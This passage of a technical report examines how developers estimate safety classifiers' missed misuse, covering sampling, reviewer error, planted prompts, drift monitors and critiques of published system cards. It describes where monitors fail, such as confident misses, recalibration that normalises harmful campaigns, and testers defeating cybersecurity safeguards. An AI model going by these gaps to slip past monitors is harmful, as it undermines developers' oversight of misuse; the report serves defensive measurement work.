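The method is efficient partly because it draws only from the highest-scoring examples, in a range that widens with each batch, but this would be dangerous for estimating missed misuse. With 5,000 flagged requests, the fifth batch would reach only the top 90,000 of the 10 million, and by then the developer would have labelled about 310 requests. The 9.9 million requests in the last group would have no chance of selection. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample missed cases, and they found the bias slight compared with the gain in precision. That is reasonable for images if nearly all the true examples score high,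 but a harmful request in an unfamiliar style may score as low as a harmless one.

Some evidence suggests such misses are common. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to predict which verdicts of three safety classifiers were wrong. They found that a classifier's score carries little information about its misses, because many missed items received a confident "safe" verdict. A developer should therefore also use other information, such as a different classifier's score or the account's history, to set the groups or each item's chance of being drawn, and should keep some purely random reviews.

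### Reviewer error

All these estimates assume that reviewers label correctly, but when harm is rare, even very careful reviewers aren't accurate enough. Suppose reviewers read a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. They recognise all 100 but also mark 0.1% of the benign requests, about 1,000, as harmful. If the classifier caught 95 of the harmful requests and passed nearly all of the mislabelled ones, its measured recall would be about 9% (96 of 1,100), even though its true recall is 95%.

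Errors distort the estimate even more in a weighted sample. In the stratified example, a single benign request wrongly marked as harmful in the last group would count as 1,980 misses and cut the estimated recall from 24% to 2.7%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 5,000 reviews would produce five such mistakes on average.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which uses the reviewers' own error rates:

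true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

*f* is the share of benign items that reviewers wrongly mark as harmful, and *r* is the share of harmful items that they recognise. In the example of a million requests, correcting with an *f* of exactly 0.1% gives the true count of 100 harmful requests. But the developer has to estimate *f*. If a check on 10,000 benign requests found 10 errors, the 95% interval for *f* would run from 0.054% to 0.184%, and the corrected count could be anywhere from below zero to about 560.

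Having a second person recheck everything marked harmful is a much better use of time, because it takes only 1,100 more reviews. The second reviewer must be good at borderline cases, since those probably confused the first one. If the recheck wrongly confirmed a tenth of the 1,000 mistakes, measured recall would still be only about 48%.

Reviewers can also overlook harmful requests, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Suppose the reviewers in the stratified example recognised every harmful request among the flagged ones but only half of those among the passed ones. The requests they reviewed just below the threshold would then include 8 harmful ones, not the 4 they found, and recall would be about 14%, not 24%. Reviewers are likely to miss harmful requests when they know that a classifier has already passed them, so they should not see its decision. The developer can measure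 how often reviewers miss harmful requests by slipping known harmful prompts into the review queue.

Automated labels cost little, so a language model could read all 495,000 requests from the last group. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have about 495 to recheck. Finding no harmful requests would still not rule them out, because the model could miss some. If it recognised 80% of harmful requests, the upper limit on hidden cases would be 75 instead of 60. The 80% would itself come from a test set, so it might not hold on live traffic.

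### Estimates from two detectors

A developer who runs two detectors on the same traffic can estimate how many harmful requests both missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose the classifier finds 60 harmful requests and a separate search finds 50, with 40 in common. The classifier therefore caught 40 of the 50 that the search found, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all harmful requests, there must be 75 in total:

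total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Between them, the two have found 70, so only 5 would remain.

This is attractive because the only passed requests anyone has to read are those the search turned up. But the calculation is valid only if the classifier catches the requests found by the search at the same rate as harmful requests in general. Requests that are easy for one detector to catch are usually easy for another trained on similar data. If the classifier and the search both missed another 175 harmful requests, the counts of 60, 50 and 40 would be the same, but the true total would be 250 and the classifier's recall would be 24% instead of 80%.

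The formula can undercount harmful requests even when both detectors catch some of every kind. Suppose there are 100 plainly worded harmful requests and 100 disguised ones, and two detectors each catch 80% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones, independently within each group. Each detector finds 90 requests, and on average 65 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 125 harmful requests instead of the true 200, and a recall of 72% for each detector instead of the true 45%.

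The formula can also give too high a total when the two detectors specialise in different subjects and so overlap too little. For misuse classifiers, shared blind spots, which make the total too low, are the more likely problem, so a developer should usually treat the result as a minimum number of harmful requests. The estimate is more believable when the second detector uses different evidence, such as payment records or a tip from outside the company, than when it is another model reading the same text.

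### Planted prompts, incident reports and account investigations

Developers have other ways to find missed cases. Each can reveal failures that a random sample would almost never include, but none gives an FNR for live misuse.

**Planted prompts** are known harmful prompts that testers send through the live service from ordinary-looking accounts. The developer knows how many there are, so it can easily calculate the share missed. As with any authored test set, that share applies only to prompts of the kind tested. Tuzhykov's study of a commercial service similarly sent every test message through the service itself in each run, so its results reflect both the vendor's models and whatever surrounds them.

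Planted prompts also show whether a classifier works at all in production, as did the red-team prompts that Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged. An offline test of the classifier alone would miss two faults that Leong reports. In one, the test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of 300 long texts the classifiers never received the harmful passage. In the other, language models used as safety monitors were limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Three of them used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, and the software treated the empty answers as a default score. A few dozen planted prompts of different lengths would probably expose such faults within a day. The developer should remove the planted prompts from the traffic before estimating prevalence, since 100 planted prompts would double the apparent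 number of harmful requests in a service that had 100 real ones.

**Incident reports** start from harm that came to light some other way. If investigators trace a cyberattack back to a conversation that the classifier passed, that is a confirmed miss, and it may reveal a type of request missing from every test set. The number of such reports is only a lower bound on the number of misses. Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report content they went looking for, and at Pinterest prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. The problem is worse for a chatbot, where the person who asked for help with an attack may be the only one who sees the answer. A year without incidents could mean a low FNR, or many misses that never led to detectable harm.

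**Account investigations** look at everything a suspicious user sent. They are good at finding harmful requests that look harmless on their own, and they often find missed requests close to ones the classifier caught. But they tend to overestimate recall, because they usually start with a flag and so leave out users the classifier missed completely. For example, if 100 users each send two harmful requests and a classifier catches each request independently with a 50% chance, it flags 75 of the users at least once on average. Those users sent 150 harmful requests, of which the classifier caught 100, so recall seems to be 67% when it is really 50%. Investigations that start with an outside tip avoid this bias, but they cover only the misuse that outsiders notice.

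### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment records a classifier's decisions without acting on them, as Anthropic's did. The developer learns the live flag rate immediately and the precision once reviewers have read a sample of flags. If the developer also records scores, it can find the requests just below a proposed threshold, which form the middle group in a stratified sample.

A shadow deployment can also compare two classifiers' recall without knowing how many harmful requests there are. Suppose reviewers confirm that the old and new classifiers both caught 50 harmful requests, the old one caught another 5 alone, and the new one caught another 20 alone. Their recalls are 55 and 70 divided by the same unknown total, so the new classifier's recall is 1.27 times as high whatever that total is. Reviewers only need to read the requests that at least one classifier flagged. The ratio is enough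 to choose between the two if their false-flag rates are also acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the better one catches 70% of harmful requests or 7%.

The comparison applies to traffic that the old classifier has already shaped. If the old classifier blocks a conversation at the second message, the new one has no third message to classify. Users also can't reword requests in response to the new classifier until it starts blocking them, so the developer should repeat the measurements once it does. Before the test begins, the developer also needs a rule for what to do if the shadow classifier reveals someone planning serious harm, because just recording the case would be unethical.

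### Privacy limits on review

In the stratified example, reviewers would read 495,000 requests from people who did nothing wrong. Some of those requests would be about illnesses, relationships or confidential work. Wei and colleagues had to justify their data processing under EU data protection law even though they used only published comments.

Removing names and account details before review helps protect privacy, but it also removes context that a reviewer may need to recognise misuse. A language model can screen the requests first so that people see only the few it flags. This is less intrusive, but the estimate then depends on the model's recall. Asking users for permission would make the review easier to justify legally, but the sample would be useless because people seeking help with an attack are unlikely to agree.

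Reviewers may not be able to sample some traffic, for example because a business customer's contract forbids the provider to keep it. The developer then knows how much of this traffic there is, but not what share of the missed cases it contains. If it makes up a fifth of all requests, the developer can estimate recall for the other four-fifths and should report that the figure covers only those requests. Assuming that recall is similar for the unreviewed fifth would be risky, because someone planning misuse has a reason to prefer the part of the service that nobody reads.

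### Drift alarms

Reviews are slow, so developers also use automatic monitors that raise an alarm when the traffic or the classifier's outputs change. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of a reference set and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two distributions exceeds a limit. It raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 test runs, each of which switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. It needed no labels, but like other comparisons of old and new traffic, it didn't estimate the classifier's error rate.

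The monitor's false alarms about drift, which are separate from the classifier's false flags on requests, are a serious problem when ordinary traffic is varied. Leong set the monitor's limit using fairly uniform benign prompts, then ran it on a mixture from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

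The experiment used one classifier and 3,768 prompts, and Leong describes it as exploratory. The mixture did not come from a real service. Live traffic could be even harder, because Leong first removed all prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. The advice to set the limit using the kind of traffic the monitor will watch is still sound.

A well-calibrated monitor of this type still can't detect rare misuse. In a simulation, Leong's monitor needed a shift in about 20% of the traffic before it raised an alarm at least 80% of the time. A method that accumulates small deviations over a longer period needed a shift in only 4%. But on the varied traffic, one run of that method raised false alarms constantly while another barely changed, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. If harmful requests rose from 0.001% to 0.01% of traffic, the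 change would be far too small for either method to detect.

### Estimating correctness without labels

Sandoval and Topcu try to estimate a safety classifier's errors from its internal state. They train two small models on labelled examples, one for items the classifier marks as safe and one for items it marks as unsafe. Each model predicts the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong. Averaging these probabilities over all the "safe" verdicts in live traffic gives an estimate of the share of passed items that are harmful, without new labels.

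Across three classifiers and two datasets, the predictions identified between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Used as an alarm, the method detected all ten kinds of harm that the researchers gradually added to the traffic, in all 100 runs. The median alarm came when the added items made up 11.5% of the traffic. An ordinary monitor of the classifier's scores did almost as well, with a median of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 tests on clean traffic, while the new method raised 14.

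For rare misuse, the averages would have to be far more accurate than anyone has shown. On 10 million passed requests, predictions that were too high by an average of 0.01 percentage points would overcount misses by 1,000. Sandoval and Topcu report a calibration error of more than one percentage point, on data where unsafe content is common. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in an average, but a developer couldn't count on that. The method also learns to recognize mistakes from labelled examples, so it may be wrong about a new kind of misuse for the same reason the classifier is.

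Recalibrating a monitor can also make it treat misuse as normal. In a further test, Sandoval and Topcu added several kinds of harm one after another, and after each successful repair they reset the monitor to treat the current mixture as normal. Two later campaigns, involving material harm and fraud, raised no alarm. Without an alarm the system requested no labels, so nobody could tell whether those campaigns had done damage. Reviewing a small random sample on a fixed schedule, with or without an alarm, would at least give the developer a chance to find out.

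## What a complete report contains, and how published ones compare

A developer who has measured error rates on test sets and estimated others on live traffic should present them together, so that readers can see the evidence behind each figure. Most of this information takes little work to write down, because the developer already needed it to run the tests.

### A report on an invented classifier

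The three tables below make up a report on a hypothetical classifier that looks for requests for help with chemical weapons. All dates are in 2026, the test examples are independent, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Chemical weapons policy, version 4. Harmful: help with making, obtaining or using a chemical weapon. Benign: everything else, including toxicology and history |
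| Classifier | Version 2.1, which reads only the user's request |
| Accounts covered | Ordinary accounts; vetted laboratories have a different threshold |
| After a flag | A slower classifier checks the request |
| Threshold | 0.82, the lowest value that flagged at most 0.1% of a random sample of May traffic |
| Use of the test set | Once, after all tuning was complete |
| Live requests scored | 99.97% in September; the rest timed out |

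| Source | Origin and date | Labelled by | Similar examples in training? | Errors | Rate (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful (FNR)* | | | | | |
| Expert prompts | Six chemists, July | Two other chemists | Yes | 15 of 300 | 5.0% (3.1–8.1%) |
| Synthetic prompts | Language model, July | One chemist | Yes | 18 of 600 | 3.0% (1.9–4.7%) |
| Red-team prompts | Outside testers, August, all attempts kept | Two chemists | No | 36 of 120 | 30.0% (22.5–38.7%) |
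| Confirmed misuse | User logs, January to June, found through outside tips | Investigators | No | 2 of 9 | 22% (6–55%) |
| *Benign (FPR)* | | | | | |
| Ordinary requests | Random sample of July traffic | Nobody; assumed benign | No | 900 of 1,000,000 | 0.090% (0.084–0.096%) |
| Hard negatives | The same six chemists, July | Two other chemists | Yes | 24 of 400 | 6.0% (4.1–8.8%) |

| Entry | Example |
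|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 92.7%. FNR weights: expert 40%, synthetic 20%, red-team 40%. FPR: ordinary requests only |
| Live flag rate | 0.085% of 90 million requests in September (76,500 flags) |
| Reviewed precision | 1.5% (1.1–2.1%), from 30 harmful requests among 2,000 randomly chosen flags |
| Live FNR | Unknown. Reviewers found nothing harmful in 20,000 randomly chosen passed requests, which is compatible with an FNR of up to about 92% |

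The weights behind the balanced accuracy are the developer's guess at the mix of live misuse. Counting each expert, synthetic and red-team prompt equally would give a balanced accuracy of 96.6%, because the 600 synthetic prompts would outweigh the 120 red-team ones. The FPR uses only ordinary requests because a random sample already contains hard negatives in their live proportion.

An FNR of 5% and an upper bound of 92% on the live FNR can both be correct, though a developer may not want to print them in the same report. The reviewed precision implies that the classifier caught about 1,150 harmful requests in September. By the rule of three, finding no harmful requests in a sample of 20,000 passed requests still allows for up to about 13,500 misses. The developer can add a projection of the live FNR if the assumptions appear next to it. With the weights in the table, the live FNR would be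 14.6%. If a fifth of live misuse resembled none of the three weighted sources, it would be between 11.7% and 31.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

### What a developer can withhold

Some of these entries could help people get past the classifier. Attackers could learn where the boundary lies from the policy's exact wording, and what to try from a detailed description of the red-team prompts and their 30% FNR. A developer could instead summarise the policy and call the red-team prompts "source C". Readers would still learn that one source has a high FNR, but they couldn't tell whether the sources cover the misuse that worries them, or choose sensible weights of their own.

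Outsiders need to know how the developer chose the threshold and whether every rate in the report uses it. The threshold's numerical value matters little to them because they normally don't see the scores.

Security rarely justifies leaving out the number of examples, the intervals or the labelling method. Without the counts, an FNR of 5% could mean 1 miss in 20, with an interval of 0.9% to 23.6%, or 500 misses in 10,000, with an interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which.

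OpenAI says it publishes less than it knows for security reasons. A system card is a document about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes at release. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safeguards section publicly summarizes an internal report that also contains information attackers could use. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) describe another obstacle to companies publishing their failures, the fear of criticism or even legal liability. That fear could explain missing counts and intervals better than security does, although OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason.

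A developer can also show the sensitive entries to outside testers and publish their conclusions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' decisions in real time. In every round of testing, the institute found techniques that worked against the cybersecurity safeguards across many different requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Readers could learn that the safeguards had serious weaknesses without learning how to exploit them.

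### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code for a user. Two classifiers check its conversations for biological threats. A fast topic classifier decides whether content is about biology, and if so, a slower reasoning monitor decides whether it is dangerous under OpenAI's policy. The card gives the following results:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
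|---|---|---|
| What it should flag | Anything about biology | Weapons content and high-risk "dual-use" help |
| Test data | Prompts and replies that represent production traffic | Hard cases, including successful attacks that an earlier version missed |
| Labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The card explains where the test data came from, who labelled it, and how OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold, which was meant to catch at least 95% of biology content. It also reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both classifiers, presumably the share of checks that ran properly. It doesn't give counts, intervals or false-positive rates alongside the results, or break down the monitor's errors by type of hard case.

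The 96.0% also depends on synthetic labels. If a language model produced them, the topic classifier's recall partly measures how often the classifier agrees with that model. Any obscure biology that both missed would be counted as correctly passed.

OpenAI reported the same recall and precision for the reasoning monitor when it released GPT-5 the following month. Both sets of figures probably came from one test of the same monitor, but a test date and version number would have made that clear.

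#### Why the two recalls can't be multiplied

Since the system blocks content only if both classifiers flag it, a reader might multiply 96.0% by 83.8% and conclude that it catches about 80% of harmful requests. The correct formula for a single check does have two factors:

system recall = share of harmful requests escalated × share of those escalated requests that the monitor flags

The card contains neither factor. The topic classifier's 96.0% is its recall on biology content in general, which is mostly harmless. The classifier might escalate nearly every request that names a dangerous pathogen and far fewer of those that avoid biological terms. The monitor's 83.8% is its recall on deliberately hard cases, some of which OpenAI included because an earlier version had missed them. Its recall could be much higher on plainly worded requests and much lower on a new style of attack.

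The next table shows how far the result could move. The first and last rows are invented.

| Harmful requests | Escalated | Flagged, of those escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly plain | 99.5% | 97% | 96.5% |
| The card's two recalls, multiplied | 96.0% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| Mostly disguised | 75% | 60% | 45% |

Multiplying recalls is often criticized because two classifiers may miss the same requests, but that overlap makes little difference here. If both published recalls applied to the same set of harmful requests, the system would catch 79.8% of them if no request escaped both classifiers, and 83.8% if the monitor would also have missed every request that the topic classifier missed. The recalls come from different test sets, which is a much bigger problem than the overlap.

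The system also checks a conversation at several points, so a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. OpenAI could measure all of this by sending planted prompts through the whole system.

#### Recovering the false-positive rate

The card gives precision instead of the FPR, and readers can't convert one into the other without knowing what share of the test examples were positive, meaning examples that the classifier should flag. If that share is *q*, then

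FPR = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

For the topic classifier, recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision is 0.96 × 0.263 ÷ 0.737, or about 0.343. The result then depends entirely on *q*:

| Positive share of the test set | Topic classifier: FPR | Topic classifier: balanced accuracy | Reasoning monitor: FPR | Reasoning monitor: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 0.5% | 91.7% |
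| 10% | 3.8% | 96.1% | 5.1% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 34.3% | 80.9% | 45.7% | 69.0% |

The same published figures could therefore come from an excellent topic classifier or a poor one. The upper rows are more plausible, because the test data represent production traffic and biology is unlikely to make up half of what people discuss with ChatGPT. But OpenAI may have added biology examples to measure recall more precisely.

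If OpenAI had published the share of test examples that the topic classifier flagged, readers could multiply that share by precision and divide by recall to get *q*, the share of examples about biology, and then calculate the FPR. A flagged share of 13%, for instance, would give a *q* of 10% and an FPR of 3.8%.

Even with *q*, the monitor's FPR would apply only to the hard set. Its FPR on ordinary biology conversations is the more important omission, because a false flag can block a legitimate answer. OpenAI does say that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

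### OpenAI's cards in 2026

A year later, the card for GPT-5.6 covered cybersecurity as well as biology and gave results for the whole two-stage system. The table compares the two cards' sections on classifier design and testing.

| Entry | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Three categories of biological content, in outline | Examples of restricted help in two domains |
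| Threshold | Rule given for the topic classifier | Not given |
| Sources | Described separately for each classifier | Production traffic, investigations and synthetic examples, reported together |
| Labels | Synthetic for one classifier, experts for the other | Checked by experts and OpenAI staff |
| Recall | For each classifier | For the whole system, by domain |
| Precision | For each classifier | Not given |
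| FPR, counts and intervals | Not given | Not given |
| Live flag rate and FNR | Not given | Not given |

The newer card solves the multiplication problem, but without precision or an FPR the recall is hard to judge. The recall figures are:

| | User's prompt | Model's reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall on either prompts or replies, so a conversation presumably counts as caught if the system flags either one. If the misses on prompts and replies were independent, the system would miss only 1.3% of the biology conversations and 5.1% of the cybersecurity ones, but it missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies raised recall by less than one percentage point, though flagging a prompt can still stop a harmful reply before the model writes it.

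Here too, readers can't calculate a confidence interval without the missing counts. If all three biology figures come from the same conversations, there must be at least 155 of them. The interval for the overall recall would be 90.1% to 97.4% with 155 conversations and 94.3% to 95.2% with 10,000.

OpenAI also says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in this release, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The increase could come from better detection, a lower threshold or a broader policy.

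#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built the monitor's test set for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) from the same kinds of material as in July and again tested the two stages together. The card repeats the GPT-5.4 card's warning that error rates on challenging production examples do not represent average traffic. This warning is about the model's own answers, which OpenAI tested with the other safeguards switched off. It would apply equally well to the monitor, because OpenAI made that test set deliberately difficult too.

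The card also includes an outside test in which SecureBio ran its BioTIER prompts on a version of Astra with safeguards on. The rates below come from that test.

| | FNR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% | 89.1% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but it refused nearly five times as many benign ones. Balanced accuracy alone would not show this tradeoff. The test counts both model refusals and classifier blocks, so its error rates describe the whole system.

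SecureBio's 66.2% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the 94.8% recall that OpenAI reported for the biology monitor on its own test set. The two results are compatible because SecureBio decided which prompts a system should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. But someone who read only OpenAI's figure would probably have expected a higher refusal rate in SecureBio's test.

A single set of error rates also can't describe Astra for every user, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and looser ones to vetted researchers. A complete report would state which configuration each test used and give separate rates where the classifiers behave differently.

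These figures also need updating for each new model. OpenAI's newer topic classifiers read a model's internal activations, and the company trains and tunes them separately for every model. An old threshold can fail badly, as it did for Shire and Kim's probes, which stayed fixed while the underlying model changed. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so even the September results describe an older system.

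### Anthropic and Google

In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model's cybersecurity safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, which fills the policy entry. It also says that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce the classifiers' false-positive rate. Users can therefore expect extra false flags, but the summary doesn't give their number.

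In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and said that it triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests, according to TecAdmin. The effect on users depends on the earlier FPR. On 10 million benign requests, a 55% cut removes 55,000 false flags if the earlier FPR was 1%, but only 550 if it was 0.01%. The change in the FNR also matters, as it did with the biology update to Fable 5 in August.

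Both companies' research papers supply other entries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives live flag rates, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini probes gives error rates by source. These papers are good evidence about the classifier designs, but a customer needs figures for the classifier version used with the model on sale. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and an error rate measured on an earlier model's probe may not apply to any of them.

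### A card for a single classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a single classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which is free for vetted organisations. The card has separate sections on offline tests, demographic groups, live evaluation, precision in live use and the choice of the released version. It comes much closer to the full set of entries than the few paragraphs about a classifier in a language model's card.

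Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The company also says that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result, since 1 ÷ 0.52 is about 1.9. The comparison is good evidence that the new tool wastes less of reviewers' time, but it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

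Reviewers at fal, a company that tested the classifier early, confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. This figure is a precision measured by reviewing flags from real use, which the classifier sections of the language-model cards don't report. It covers only one company's images, and precision is probably lower for flags with lower scores.

The card also shows why a breakdown by group can matter as much as one by source. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, an FNR of about 39%. For the other reported racial groups, it caught 84.5% to 90.3%, an FNR of about 10% to 16%.

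Rodriguez and colleagues think similar gaps probably exist in other companies' child-safety classifiers, but those companies publish no model cards, so outsiders can't check. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of its 61.3% figure might choose one that performs worse.
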